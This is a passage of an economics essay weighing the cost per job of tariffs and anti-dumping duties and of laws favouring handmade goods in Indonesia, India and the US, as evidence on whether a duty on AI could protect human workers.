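The 2018 US safeguard on washing machines imposed a tariff of up to 50% on imports from nearly every country. *The Production Relocation and Price Effects of US Trade Policy* (Flaaen, Hortaçsu and Tintelnot, 2020) compared washer prices with those of other appliances and found that washer prices rose by nearly 12%. Dryer prices rose by the same proportion, although the tariff did not cover dryers. Shops often sell the two as a matching pair, so a manufacturer can recover the cost of the tariff on either machine. American brands raised their prices too.

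Prices rose by about $86 per washer and $92 per dryer, which cost buyers a little over $1.5 billion a year in total. The table uses round sales figures of 10 million washers and 7.5 million dryers, which would produce that total. The government collected $82 million in tariffs. The gain was about 1,800 jobs, with 1,000 at a new Samsung factory, 600 at a new LG factory and 200 at Whirlpool, the American company that had asked for protection.

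| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Washers: 10 million × $86 | $860 million |
| Dryers: 7.5 million × $92 | $690 million |
| Extra cost to buyers | $1,550 million |
| Cost after subtracting $82 million in tariff revenue | $1,468 million |
| Divided by 1,800 jobs | About $816,000 per job, per year |

Without the dryers, the cost would be about $432,000, so nearly half of the total cost came from a product the tariff did not cover. Few buyers would have noticed, since the price increase was under $100 a machine.

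The number of jobs is the weakest input because it comes from company announcements, and Samsung and LG announced their factories in 2017, before the tariff began. They may have done so because they expected the tariff, in which case the jobs can still be attributed to it. But if half of the jobs would have come anyway, the cost per job doubles to $1.6 million. Counting new jobs at the factories' suppliers would lower it.

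The United States had already tried narrower measures, imposing anti-dumping duties on washers from South Korea in 2012 and from China in 2016. Prices barely moved, because the manufacturers shifted production to other countries. The duties cost buyers little, but they can't have helped American factories much either, since a factory gains from a duty mainly when its competitors' prices rise.

### Tyres

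The duties that the Obama administration put on Chinese tyres in 2009 had a similar estimated cost per job. Gary Hufbauer and Sean Lowry of the Peterson Institute, a research organisation that generally favours open trade, compared the average value of imported tyres before and after the duties began. The average Chinese tyre went from about $31 to $39, and American manufacturers raised their own prices by 3.2%, according to CNN's *Obama got tough on China. It cost U.S. jobs and raised prices* (2017). Hufbauer and Lowry put the extra cost to buyers at $1.1 billion. Davis, writing for the trade press, reports that they credited the duties with saving about 1,200 jobs, at a cost of at least $900,000 each.

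The $1.1 billion estimate is probably too high because it comes from comparing prices before and after the duties, which treats every price change in between as an effect of the duties. Natural rubber more than doubled in price during that period, which would have made tyres more expensive anyway.

The figure of 1,200 jobs may also be too high. Chung, Lee and Osang (2016), in *Did China tire safeguard save U.S. workers?*, found no effect on total employment or average wages in the American tyre industry, because tyres from other countries replaced the Chinese ones. If they are right, buyers paid more without saving any jobs, so there is no cost per job to calculate.

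Hufbauer and Lowry also estimated that the duties eliminated 3,731 jobs in shops, because people who spend more on tyres have less to spend on other things. That is one lost job for every $295,000 of extra spending on tyres, but this figure is a poor guide to the net effect on jobs because tyre makers and the Treasury also spend the money they receive. The losses from China's response are easier to measure. China put penalties on American chicken parts, which according to the study cost producers $1 billion in sales, nearly as much as the duties cost tyre buyers.

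### What the cost per job leaves out

Dividing buyers' costs by the number of jobs treats all the extra money as lost, when much of it goes to others in the country. Tariff revenue pays for public services or lowers other taxes, and higher prices also become profits and wages at domestic firms. In one version of Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal's model of the 2025 American tariffs, higher prices cost Americans the equivalent of $757 billion, but higher incomes and tariff revenue offset nearly all of it. The net loss was $38 billion, about a twentieth of what buyers' costs alone would suggest.

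For washing machines the correction is probably smaller, because part of the extra profit went to Samsung and LG, which are South Korean. If half of the $1,468 million stayed in the United States, the net cost would still be about $408,000 per job, several times what a factory worker earns. Moving money from families buying washers to Whirlpool shareholders may still do harm, even when both are American.

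The calculation also leaves out the value of a stable community, even though job losses like those from the China shock fall heavily on a few towns. When a town's main factory closes, its shops lose customers and its schools lose tax revenue. A measure that keeps the factory open prevents those losses too.

This argument is stronger when a measure preserves an old workplace than when it creates a new one. Of the 1,800 washing-machine jobs, 1,600 were at new factories, which may have helped the towns that got them but did not save an existing community from collapse. The argument is also weaker for AI than for furniture or textiles if exposure to AI is spread as evenly across the country as the Economic Innovation Group's figures suggest. It would be strongest for places that depend on one kind of office work, such as a town with a large call centre.

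The calculation also understates the cost of protection because it leaves out people who put off buying a washer because of the price, and workers who lose their jobs because their employer has to buy the protected product at a higher price. Those job losses hardly matter for washers, but they are the most important factor for steel.

### Steel, and the people who work with it

In March 2002, President George W. Bush imposed safeguard tariffs of 8% to 30% on more than 170 steel products. He removed them in December 2003 after losing a WTO case. Industries that used a lot of steel, such as metal parts and machinery, employed nearly ten times as many people as the protected steel industries.

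Lake and Liu (2025), in *Local Labor Market Effects of the 2002 Bush Steel Tariffs*, studied how the tariffs affected jobs in steelmaking and in the industries that use steel. They estimated each local area's exposure by multiplying the tariff by the amount of taxed steel its industries needed per worker, then checked whether employment fell further in more exposed areas. They made a similar measure of how much protection each area's steelmakers received. Steel employment did not rise noticeably where there was more protection. But areas that relied on steel lost jobs in steel-using industries, and the losses lasted for years after the tariffs ended.

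In a 2022 draft, Lake and Liu report that the steel industry's profits rose from 20.8% of the value of its shipments in 2001 to 33.1% in 2004. But the industry had been replacing old mills with plants that needed fewer people, and higher prices did not reverse this. That is a problem for policies that try to protect workers by protecting their employers.

The steel tariff lasted under two years, but Cox (2022), in *The Long-Term Impact of Steel Tariffs on U.S. Manufacturing*, found a persistent fall in exports from the American industries that used the taxed steel. Foreign customers had moved to suppliers in other countries, and because changing suppliers is costly, they had little reason to return when American prices fell. Lake and Liu found that areas with more college graduates than the median recovered fairly quickly, while those with fewer were still behind five years later. The losses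 occurred almost entirely in areas that specialised in steel-using industries.

Estimates of how many jobs steel users lost range from 26,000 to 200,000. The lower figure is from another Peterson Institute study. The famous higher figure is from a study that consultants did for a lobby group of steel users. They had 36 months of data and tried to explain employment using only steel prices and total manufacturing employment, which is very little evidence for such a large claim. The Mercatus Center's *The Downstream Costs of Trade Remedy Regulations* repeats the figure as fact and points out that it exceeds the steel industry's entire workforce.

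Lake and Liu's results imply a loss of about 110,000 jobs in 2003, which they offer only as a rough estimate. They measure how much worse exposed areas did than others, so to get a national total they have to assume that areas with no exposure lost no jobs.

A more serious doubt is that, in the 2022 draft, over half of the effect measured for 2003 was already there in 2001, before any tariff existed. Lake and Liu include 2001 because Bush requested the steel investigation that June, and firms may have reacted early. But their employment data normally count workers in mid-March, which would put the 2001 figure before even the request. A recession was also starting, and recessions are especially hard on firms that make machinery and car parts. The study controls for trends in each state and for Chinese competition, which would remove some of the recession's effect but perhaps not all. The conclusion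 that the tariffs failed to revive steel employment therefore seems safer than any particular estimate of jobs lost elsewhere.

Workers who lost jobs in steel-using factories did not necessarily stop working. The American Economic Association's *Tariffs and local labor markets* (2025) reports that the share of working-age people with jobs changed little in the exposed areas, although the displaced workers did not easily find other manufacturing jobs nearby.

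### Anti-dumping duties along the supply chain

The Mercatus Center, which campaigns for freer trade, reports that in 2018 over 75% of American anti-dumping and countervailing orders covered products that, like steel, manufacturers use as inputs. When the International Trade Commission rules on injury, it can consider only the industry that asked for help. A firm that buys the product has no standing, even if the duty would put it out of business.

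It is hard to measure what these duties do to jobs because industries ask for them when they are already in trouble. A simple comparison would find that protected industries do badly, whatever the duties achieved. Bown, Erbahar and colleagues (2025), in *Trade Protection Along Supply Chains*, address this problem by using American elections. Presidents seeking a second term tend to favour industries in swing states, which change over time for reasons largely unrelated to how industries are performing. An industry may therefore get extra protection because of where it is located. The pattern appears in presidents' first terms and vanishes in their second, when they cannot run again, which supports this explanation.

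The study finds that under trade defence measures against China from 1993 to 2016, protected industries gained jobs but the industries that bought from them lost more. Manufacturing had a net loss of about 177,000 jobs, or 7,500 a year. The net loss across the whole economy was larger, at 1.1 million jobs, or 46,000 a year, because construction and services also buy protected products.

These estimates have changed a lot between drafts. In a 2020 version, Bown and colleagues estimated that buying industries had lost 570,000 jobs. In a later version, they raised this to 1.8 million and found no significant gains in protected industries, but in the latest they do find gains. The drafts do not all count the same thing, but the changes are a reason to trust the direction of the result more than its size. The method also captures only protection that presidents gave for electoral reasons. Duties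 that officials impose on the merits of a case might do more good or less harm.

Alessandro Barattieri and Matteo Cacciatore found the same harm to buyers using a different method. They estimated that when the share of an industry's imports under anti-dumping or countervailing duties rises by one percentage point, employment in the industries it supplies falls by half a percentage point. Lake and Liu cite this estimate from the 2020 version of the paper, which found little benefit for the protected industries. Bown and colleagues describe the 2023 version as finding a small benefit.

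The clearest gains for protected firms come from Brazil. *The Employment Consequences of Anti-Dumping Tariffs* (De Souza and Li, 2022) compares investigations that ended in a duty with those that did not. This comparison is fairer than most because both groups of industries had complained about imports, although officials may have turned down the weaker cases. Duties reduced imports and raised employment in the protected industry. Employment fell among firms that bought the industry's products, and its domestic suppliers gained nothing because it imported its inputs.

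*The Employment Consequences of Anti-Dumping Tariffs* also uses a model to estimate the effects on Brazil as a whole, and finds that the duties raised employment by 0.06% and reduced welfare by 2.4%. If welfare here means roughly what people can consume, the loss for each extra job equalled what 40 average workers consume in a year. That loss looks suspiciously large for duties on a limited set of products. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal's worst main estimate of the loss from the 2025 American tariffs, which applied to almost every trading partner, is 0.13% of national income. The models differ in many ways, so the Brazilian comparison of investigations deserves more weight than the national total.

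Lawyers who bring these cases judge them by their effect on imports. In *Consumer Products from China*, Drake (2024) told a congressional commission that American duties had been effective at controlling surges of unfairly traded Chinese goods. She also listed more than a dozen products, including mattresses, steel nails and tyres, for which American producers won a case against China and then had to bring new ones against other countries. Some of the imports from those countries were evading the duties, but others were really made there, so a fall in imports from one country is not evidence that duties saved domestic jobs.

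### The tariffs of 2018, 2019 and 2025

The American tariffs of 2018 and 2019 came closer than narrow duties to testing whether protecting everything at once would work better. It might, since a manufacturer that pays more for steel could charge more for its own product. Aaron Flaaen and Justin Pierce separated three effects of the tariffs on each manufacturing industry: protection from imports, more expensive inputs, and foreign retaliation. According to Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal's summary of the results, protection raised employment, but the other two effects reduced it by more.

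David Autor, Anne Beck, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared local areas and reached a similar conclusion. Employment did not grow significantly more in the areas that the tariffs protected most than elsewhere, while areas that depended on exports hit by Chinese retaliation lost jobs. Farm subsidies offset part of that damage. A benefit that reached every area equally would not show up in this comparison. Job counts also can't be used to tell whether people who kept their jobs earned more. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal think incomes may have risen in protected areas even though employment did not.

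For 2025, they estimate that the tariffs' overall effect was between a loss of 0.13% of national income and a gain of 0.10%. A gain would require American producers to have got better prices from the rest of the world, and the data do not show whether they did. The tariffs raised customs revenue to $264 billion, 3.3 times the 2024 figure. Manufacturing employment fell by 0.53%, but it might have fallen further without the tariffs, and the boom in AI investment makes 2025 unusually hard to interpret.

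After the Supreme Court ruled against many of the tariffs in February 2026, the government replaced those with a 15% tariff on most countries, limited to 150 days unless Congress extended it. Fajgelbaum and Khandelwal found a similar overall effect when they simulated the change, but that is not evidence that jobs came back. They also calculate that the United States would have lost 0.34% of its income if every country had matched the 2025 tariffs. Most countries other than China did not retaliate, but they might if the tariffs continue, so the 2025 results may make the policy look better than it would over a longer period.

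### A duty on an input that almost everyone buys

A duty on AI would resemble the steel tariffs more than the washing-machine tariff because firms would pay most of it, and it would affect more firms than the steel tariffs did. According to Lake and Liu's 2022 draft, the average American industry used $2.67 of iron and steel for every $100 of output, including the steel in its other inputs. A 30% tariff, passed on in full, would add about 80 cents to the cost of that output. But the 20 most dependent industries used at least $14 of the taxed products per $100 of output, so their costs would rise by at least $4.20.

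Suppose firms generally spend $1 on AI for every $100 of output. A 30% duty would add only 30 cents, which most of them could absorb, but it would save hardly any translators' jobs. At the 400% needed to close the price gap in the earlier example, firms that kept buying the same amount of AI would pay an extra $4. Almost every industry would then face roughly the same added costs, relative to output, as the heavy steel users did. Costs would also build up along the supply chain, since a furniture maker would pay more for its own AI and for its accountant, bank and advertising agency, which would all use AI too.

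How well this applies to a country depends on where its AI comes from. American firms could avoid a duty on foreign AI by buying from American companies. Firms in a country that imports nearly all its AI could not, and the exporters among them would compete with foreign rivals that paid no duty. If Cox is right about steel, some of the customers these exporters lost would stay away after the duty ended.

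The steel evidence is a much weaker guide to what would happen to jobs. A carmaker cannot replace steel with workers, so when steel becomes more expensive it sells fewer cars and needs fewer people, but a firm can often replace AI with workers. Suppose an insurer needs 40 clerks to handle its claims without AI and 10 with it, and a duty on AI leads it to keep 25. Even if the insurer lost a tenth of its business because of higher premiums, it would still employ 22 or 23 clerks instead of 10. The insurer both buys the taxed input and employs the people the duty is meant to protect, which was never true of steel buyers. Where AI mainly helps people do more, a duty would work more like the steel tariffs. For example, a programmer who uses AI to win contracts she could not otherwise finish could lose her job.

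Spreading a cost widely may also do less lasting harm than concentrating it. Lake and Liu found no loss of steel-using jobs in areas that did not specialise in those industries, and they found that areas with more graduates, who hold many of the jobs most exposed to AI, recovered faster. Falling AI prices would also help, because a moderate duty might reduce firms' savings rather than raise their bills. Buyers would still bear a cost, however, and none of the duties studied here came near 400%. The effects of such a duty would also be hard to measure. Economists studied the steel duties by comparing places that used a lot of steel with places that used little, and if every industry relied on AI, few places would use little enough of it for a similar comparison.

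## What happened when countries protected handmade goods from machine-made ones?

Customs duties depend on where a product comes from, so they can't help an illustrator whose competitors are domestic firms using domestic AI. A few laws have instead taxed or banned goods based on how they were made, which is closer to what she would need. Indonesia taxes hand-rolled cigarettes less than machine-made ones, and India reserves some textiles for weavers who use hand-operated looms. The United States taxed margarine for 64 years to protect butter, but this is a looser parallel because the two products also had different ingredients.

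### Indonesia's hand-rolled cigarettes

Most Indonesian cigarettes are kretek, which contain cloves as well as tobacco. Workers rolled all of them by hand until 1968, when manufacturers began using machines. In 1979 the government tried to save rollers' jobs by requiring small and medium-sized firms to make two hand-rolled cigarettes for every machine-made one. The rule exempted large firms, giving them an advantage in the growing market for filter cigarettes, according to the World Bank's *The Economics of Kretek Rolling in Indonesia*. In 1987 the government turned to taxes, charging 5% to 7% of the retail price on hand-rolled kretek and 35% to 37% on machine-made ones.

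The tax is now a fixed sum per cigarette, with lower rates for manufacturers that produce less. The table gives the 2025 rates and estimated shop prices. *The Path to Excise Tax Reform* (Melinda, Kamilah and Amalia, 2025) sets out the rates in full, and the prices come from Economics for Health's *Raising and Simplifying the Cigarette Excise Tax in Indonesia*. The last column shows the price minus the tax.

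| Clove cigarette (rupiah each) | Tax | Shop price | Price minus tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-made, Tier I (largest producers) | 1,231 | 2,175 | 944 |
| Machine-made, Tier II | 746 | 1,370 | 624 |
| Hand-rolled, Tier I, expensive brands | 483 | 1,837 | 1,354 |
| Hand-rolled, Tier I, cheaper brands | 378 | 1,444 | 1,066 |
| Hand-rolled, Tier II | 223 | 1,187 | 964 |
| Hand-rolled, Tier III (smallest producers) | 122 | 898 | 776 |

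The top tax rate here is about 7.5 US cents, ten times the lowest. With the tax, the cheapest hand-rolled cigarette costs a third less than the cheapest machine-made one, but without it, the hand-rolled cigarette would cost 24% more. This comparison is rough because manufacturers would set different prices if the tax changed, but it suggests that hand-rolling was never far from competitive. In the earlier translation example, a person charges five times as much as AI, so a government would need a far larger tax to make the person cheaper.

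Many smokers have switched to hand-rolled cigarettes. Between 2019 and 2024, machine-made kretek fell from 74% of Indonesia's tobacco production to 49%, while hand-rolled kretek rose from 19% to 42%. These figures sometimes appear as shares of tax revenue, which cannot be right. Economics for Health gives similar shares of cigarette production for 2024, with machine-made kretek at 52.8% and hand-rolled at 44.3%, and multiplying these by the tax rates shows that hand-rolled cigarettes bring in only about a sixth of the revenue.

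From 2022 to 2024, the government widened the tax gap by raising the Tier I rate for machine-made kretek by 25% and the Tier III rate for hand-rolled kretek by 6%. Melinda and colleagues say smokers shifted to hand-rolled cigarettes because of their low prices and higher nicotine and tar, and don't suggest that concern for the rollers played a part.

### What the rollers gained

The shift almost certainly created work, though Melinda and colleagues could find no national count of hand-rollers. Production of hand-rolled cigarettes rose by about 45 billion between 2022 and 2024, according to customs data. A worker at a large factory told World Bank researchers that people there could roll 4,000 a day, which is a million in a year of 250 working days. At that rate, the extra cigarettes would need about 45,000 full-time rollers, plus workers to trim and pack the cigarettes. Some of this work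 probably went to existing staff, since only a third of workers in the World Bank's survey were full-time.

That survey, published in 2017, covered 720 workers' households in two districts. About 94% of the workers were women, and those paid by the day typically earned 40,000 rupiah (about $3). Only 15% had a written contract, but 88% said they would get severance pay if they lost their job. On average they had been with the same firm for almost 18 years. Tobacco factories paid 14% to 16% more than comparable workers earned elsewhere in manufacturing. Even so, 82% of the workers did not want their children to do the same work. Melinda and colleagues, whose organisation receives funding from an anti-smoking campaign, cite an ethnographic study that found hand deformities, nerve disorders and kidney problems among rollers.

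Very little of the tax advantage reaches these workers as wages. The large factory paid 50,000 rupiah for rolling 4,000 cigarettes and 30,000 for trimming the ends, or 20 rupiah per cigarette in total. Large firms now owe at least 748 rupiah less tax on a hand-rolled cigarette than on a machine-made one. Even if pay has doubled since the survey, the government gives up almost 19 rupiah in tax for every rupiah the factory pays its rollers and trimmers. Smokers get much of the rest through lower prices, and some of it covers the other costs of hand production or becomes profit.

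Large companies are well placed to collect that profit. Philip Morris International controls Sampoerna, one of the main kretek makers, and British American Tobacco has a majority stake in another, Bentoel. About 73% of the workers surveyed were at firms with more than 500 employees. The size tiers were meant to help small producers, but officials measure a firm's output separately for each type of cigarette, so a company that makes many cigarettes by machine can qualify for a low tier on its hand-rolled ones. Melinda and colleagues describe firms that switch from machines to hand-rolling, and firms that limit their output to stay in a lower tier. They treat both as manipulation. Limiting output saves a company tax without creating any work, but switching to hand-rolling is what a government trying to protect manual work would want.

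### The cost in health and revenue

Cheap hand-rolled cigarettes give smokers an alternative to quitting when other brands get more expensive. Government tests in 2024 found up to 57 milligrams of tar in a hand-rolled kretek, compared with 51 in a machine-made kretek and 18 in a cigarette without cloves. Few studies separate the health effects of hand-rolled kretek from those of other cigarettes, so nobody knows how many deaths the lower tax has caused. Melinda and colleagues put the total cost of tobacco-related disease at 411 trillion rupiah in 2019, almost twice what the tobacco tax raised in 2024.

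Cheap human translation would do no comparable harm, but any tax that favours human work could lose revenue in the same way, because the better it works, the more buyers switch to the lower-taxed product. Indonesia missed its tobacco tax target by 8% in 2023, and revenue in 2024 was still slightly below its 2022 level despite two rounds of tax increases.

The World Bank estimated that a reform raising the lowest tax rate on hand-rolled cigarettes by 150%, along with other rates, would eliminate 2,245 hand-rolling jobs. The Bank's report puts this at 0.22% of the workforce, but it is 0.7% of the 307,793 kretek workers counted in the same report. The estimate of job losses looks too low, given how readily smokers have since switched between hand-rolled and machine-made cigarettes. But the financial argument for the reform still holds. The Bank expected the reform to raise an extra 10.9 trillion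 rupiah a year in revenue and workers to lose 14.3 billion in income. Even if workers lost 100 times as much, replacing their income would take only 13% of the extra revenue.

In 2017 the government planned to cut the tax tiers from ten to five by 2021, but the industry resisted and the government abandoned the plan within a year. In 2025 there were eight tiers. The preference for hand-rolling is now almost 40 years old, and it has no built-in end because it protects new rollers as well as those who were working when it began.

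### India's reserved textiles

India has tried to protect hand weavers by banning power looms from making certain textiles. *The Handlooms (Reservation of Articles for Production) Act, 1985* (Parliament of India, 1985) lets the government reserve textiles for handlooms, defined as any looms other than power looms. The government reserved 22 articles in August 1986, including saris, towels and woollen blankets, according to the upper house of parliament's record *Reservation of Articles for Exclusive Production by Handlooms* (Rajya Sabha, 1994). A 1996 order reduced the list to 11 categories, and *National Handloom Day 2026* (Press Information Bureau, 2026) confirms that 11 remain.

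Each category has a technical definition. The version on Indian Kanoon, a legal database, covers a lungi (a cloth worn around the waist) only if it has coloured checks or stripes and at least 64 lengthwise threads per inch. It reserves patterned bed sheets but not plain ones. A power loom can therefore lawfully make a plain sheet or a lungi with 60 threads per inch, and a buyer may be happy with either.

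Power-loom owners challenged the Act, and it was on hold from November 1987 until the Supreme Court of India upheld it in *Parvej Aktar v. Union Of India* (1993). The judges held that hand weavers and power looms were different enough for the law to treat them differently. Hand weavers were poor and mostly rural and had no other work, and the constitution directs the government to promote cottage industries. The judges said that even a complete ban on power-loom production of these goods could be reasonable, since the owners could weave other things.

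The court also noted that power looms had multiplied even though India had reserved some textiles for handlooms since 1950. It took this as evidence that the policy did not seriously harm power loom owners, but it is equally good evidence that the policy had not done much for hand weavers. The court quoted a government study team, which had found that the earlier rules were "honoured more in breach than in compliance". Those rules let workshops with four or fewer power looms make some of the reserved goods, and once the cloth had left a workshop, officials could rarely prove how many looms the workshop's owner had.

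The 1985 Act closed that gap by banning all power looms from making reserved goods, and it let inspectors enter workshops and seize looms. It is much easier to catch a power loom weaving a sari than to work out afterwards how the sari was woven. Officials inspected about 1.1 million power looms and opened 218 police cases in the roughly four years to February 2022, according to Global Textile Source's *11 Textiles articles with certain technical specifications are exclusively reserved for production*. The Ministry of Textiles reports about 1.2 million more inspections and 242 more cases from then until partway through 2025–26. In both periods, officials opened about one case for every 5,000 looms inspected.

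Such a low rate could mean that almost everyone obeys the law or that inspectors miss most violations. The government has done little to find out. In 2015 it told the Lok Sabha that it had not assessed the effect of power looms on the production of saris, towels and similar goods (*Impact of Powerloom Cloth Making Units*, 2015). In June 2026 the government halved the maximum prison term for breaking a reservation to three months, but raised the fine from 5,000 rupees per loom to between 10,000 and 25,000 (at most about $263 at the exchange rate Apparel Resources uses).

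### Subsidised yarn that went to power looms

India also made yarn cheaper for hand weavers. They usually buy it in loose loops called hanks, which are easy to dye, while power looms normally use yarn wound on cones. The government taxed hank yarn lightly or not at all and taxed cone yarn more, assuming that each form of yarn would be used only on its usual type of loom.

Power-loom owners could buy hank yarn, pay to have it rewound, and still save money. Narayana (1992), in *Hank Yarn Diversion to the Powerloom Sector*, estimated that they were using 21% to 53% of the country's hank yarn. Their demand seems to have pushed up its price, so a subsidy meant for hand weavers may have made their yarn harder to afford. Narayana recommended taxing all yarn at the same rate and spending the proceeds on promoting handloom cloth. A government that taxed AI but exempted translators who use it would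 have a similar problem, because an AI subscription is even easier to pass on than yarn.

### How many weavers were left

The number of handloom weavers and allied workers, such as dyers, in India fell from 6.55 million in 1995–96 to 4.33 million in 2009–10, according to Fibre2Fashion's *Number of Indian handloom workers down nearly 34%* (2012). By the 2019–20 official census it was 3.52 million, 46% lower than in 1995–96. When asked whether weavers are leaving the trade, the government has cited the rise in households doing this work, from 2.78 million to 3.14 million between the last two censuses. But the average number of workers per household fell from 1.6 to 1.1, which would fit a trade in which one family member still weaves and the others now do something else.

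Most of those who stayed are poor. Textile Value Chain's *Number and Per Capita Income of Handloom Weavers* (2020) reports that 67% of handloom households earned less than 5,000 rupees (about $70) a month in 2019–20. The Ministry of Textiles says the Minimum Wages Act does not apply to them, because weaving is mainly a household activity.

The reservations did not preserve handloom weaving as an occupation or make it pay well, but this doesn't prove that they failed, since the number of weavers might have fallen faster without them. Some of the weavers who left will also have moved to better jobs. The ban also restricted power loom workers, who were hardly rich themselves. A 2013 survey, cited in Technical Textiles' *Powerloom Sector in India's Textiles*, counted 4.4 million people, more than the handloom industry now employs, working on 2.5 million power looms.

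The government has had better results, by its own figures, from improving weavers' equipment. It subsidises electronic jacquards, which use digital controls to lift individual threads to create a pattern. The Press Information Bureau, which publicises the government's work, reports that they raised weavers' average daily wages from 360 rupees to 560, but it gives no comparison with weavers who did not get one. The policy also shows how hard it is to keep a fixed definition of handmade. *Counting Handloom Weavers in India*, by the research institute NCAER, describes a handloom as a loom used without any electricity, yet the government is paying to add electronics to handlooms. A definition of human-made writing or illustration would run into the same difficulty as soon as the people it protected began using AI for part of the job.

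### When India stopped reserving products for small firms

India also used to reserve hundreds of manufactured products for small firms, partly because it expected them to employ more people than large factories would. It removed most of these reservations between the late 1990s and 2015. *In with the Big, Out with the Small* (Martin, Nataraj and Harrison, 2017) found that employment and wages then grew faster in districts where more people worked in the affected industries. The gains came largely from firms that began making the previously reserved products, and outweighed the losses at firms the reservations had protected.

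In this case protection had held back the employment it was supposed to preserve. The reservations capped how much a firm could invest in plant and machinery, so they restricted its equipment as well as its size. But the result may be a poor guide to AI, because a design company that grows by using AI may not have to hire anyone, whereas an Indian clothing company that was free to buy more sewing machines in the 2000s still had to hire people to run them.

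### American margarine

Margarine was a cheap substitute for butter, and once manufacturers dyed it yellow, many buyers could not tell them apart. Dairy farmers complained of fraud as well as lost sales. In 1886 the US Congress put a tax of 2 cents a pound on margarine and charged annual licence fees of $600 for manufacturers and $48 for shops. In 1902 it raised the tax to 10 cents a pound for margarine with added yellow colouring and cut it to a quarter of a cent for the rest. Dairies often coloured their butter too, because it was pale in winter, but they paid no such tax.

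The higher rate made yellow margarine about as expensive as some butter, and sales fell at first. Manufacturers then sold white margarine with a packet of dye for customers to mix in at home. Others used palm oil that was naturally yellow, until Congress changed the law in 1931 to tax that as well. Taxing the colour was easy to administer because an inspector only had to look at the product, but manufacturers could also see exactly what to leave out to avoid the tax. A tax on finished AI illustrations would encourage similar avoidance, since a company could sell a nearly finished picture that customers complete with one click.

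Butter remained far more popular than margarine until the Second World War, when shortages and rationing led many families to switch. It is hard to say how much of butter's earlier lead was due to the tax, because many people preferred the taste of butter. The tax protected the farmers who supplied the milk more than it protected manual workers, because factories were making a growing share of the country's butter.

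Southern cotton farmers and Midwestern soybean farmers gained a reason to oppose the tax when manufacturers began making margarine from American cottonseed and soybean oil instead of mostly animal fat and imported oils. Housewives were also tired of mixing in the dye. Congress repealed the tax in 1950. Wisconsin, a dairy state, kept its own ban on yellow margarine until 1967.

### Demand, workers, policing and endings

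| | Did demand shift? | Did workers gain? | How did officials police the line? | Did the measure end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesia's cigarette tax | Yes, strongly | More work, at low pay | Factory registration and tax stamps | No |
| India's handloom ban | No clear evidence | Their numbers fell and most stayed poor | Inspecting power looms | No, but the list is half as long |
| India's small-firm reservations | Protected firms kept the market by law | Employment and wages grew faster after the end | Limits on a firm's investment in equipment | Yes, by 2015 |
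| US margarine taxes | Probably, for some decades | Farmers probably did; little evidence on workers | The product's colour, and tax stamps | Yes, in 1950 |

Indonesia's measure changed what people bought and India's did not, and the main reason seems to be price. An Indian family that wants a cheap lungi can save money by buying power-loom cloth, whether it falls just outside the legal definition or breaks the law. An Indonesian smoker saves money by buying the handmade product, so the tax works even if smokers feel no loyalty to the people who made it. A similar tax could help in occupations where human work costs only slightly more than AI, but it would do little for translators unless the government were willing to set it at several times the price of the AI service.

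Indonesia and India could also send inspectors to look for machines. Rolling machines and power looms are large and noisy and stay in one place, but an illustrator's computer looks the same whether she drew the picture or generated it with AI. Detecting AI-made work, which a later section covers, would therefore be harder than finding these machines.

None of the measures ended because the people it protected had learned to compete or had all found other work. The margarine tax ended when other farmers had more to gain from repeal than dairy farmers had to lose. Indonesia's cigarette tax has survived partly because it benefits large companies as well as hand-rollers.

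## Who would control such measures, and whom would they serve?

Indonesia's government lowered the tax on hand-rolled cigarettes to protect the people who roll them, but large tobacco companies also profit from the lower rate, and the industry has resisted attempts to simplify the tax. This is an example of capture, in which the firms or groups that gain from a public measure steer it. Capture can happen without bribery, simply because the people who gain from a measure have more reason to fight for it than the people who pay for it.

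A family that paid an extra $86 for a washing machine because of the 2018 tariff had little reason to spend an afternoon opposing it. Whirlpool, which had asked for the tariff, could hope to gain millions. The trade scholars Cumby and Moran call trade policy a classic case of the collective-goods problem, in which people who share a small interest each leave others to defend it.

American anti-dumping law adds to the producers' advantage because it does not let officials weigh the harm a duty does to buyers. Buyers can still testify, and their testimony may influence the decision. Liu (2026), in *Opening the Tariff Toolkit*, quotes a petitioners' lawyer who says such testimony "kind of gives me indigestion", and cites research by Jeremy Caddel which found that the International Trade Commission was less likely to find injury when domestic firms testified against a petition.

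Petitioners also write the first definition of the product. Lawyers told Liu that they make it broad enough to stop foreign sellers avoiding the duty by slightly altering the product, but narrow enough to leave out profitable products that would weaken the evidence of injury. Illustrators might do the same by bringing a case about children's books and leaving out advertising, if advertising work had not declined. Officials can change the definition, but they start from the petitioner's version.

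### Evidence of political influence

The Commission's members are supposed to judge injury on the evidence. Hansen and Prusa (1997), in *The Economics and Politics of Trade Policy*, modelled their rulings using data on each industry's condition, imports and political connections. Economic and political factors both had a significant effect. Having representatives on the congressional committees that oversee the Commission helped an industry, as did giving money through political action committees, which fund election campaigns. Hansen and Prusa point out that an industry can increase political pressure much more easily than its own injury. Well-connected industries may also have better lawyers, so the study doesn't prove that the connections themselves won the cases.

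The swing-state study by Bown and colleagues is stronger evidence. Its measure of political advantage combines an industry's share of manufacturing jobs in the states likely to decide a presidential election with the number of anti-dumping petitions it filed between 1980 and 1987. When an industry's share of those jobs rises by a tenth of a percentage point, its estimated chance of protection against China rises by about 1 percentage point if it filed no petitions in those years, and by about 2.7 points if it filed ten. The average chance was 14%. When Bown and colleagues made 1,000 random reshuffles of the elections in which each state mattered, the combined measure's average effect was almost zero.

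The same study tested whether presidents gave an industry less protection when the industries that buy its product were also important in swing states. The estimated effect was in that direction but was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Steel users in Ohio, for example, could lose from a steel duty without having much influence over it.

The effect was also much smaller for measures against all countries than for measures against China alone. One reason Bown and colleagues give is that officials have more discretion over China, since they can use another country's prices to calculate dumping. Officials would also have wide discretion in an AI case. DeepSeek's dumping margin, for example, could be anything from zero to about 150%, and politicians would have an interest in which figure officials chose.

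### Paying the petitioners

In 2000 Congress gave firms a further reason to support petitions. The Byrd Amendment divided the anti-dumping and countervailing duties collected each year among the domestic producers that had brought or supported the case. In its first four years it paid out about $1 billion, and nearly half went to five companies.

A producer that had opposed the petition received none of the duties, even if it made the same product and faced the same imports. The bearing maker SKF, which had opposed a petition in the 1980s, challenged this rule in court and lost on appeal in 2009. The rule gave firms a reason to support petitions they might otherwise have ignored. If five equal producers could expect to share $50 million in duties, supporting the petition was worth $10 million to each, whether or not imports had done it much harm.

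The WTO ruled against the Byrd Amendment in 2003 because it penalised dumping in a way that the agreements do not allow. Congress repealed it in 2006, but the government kept distributing duties on goods that entered the country before October 2007.

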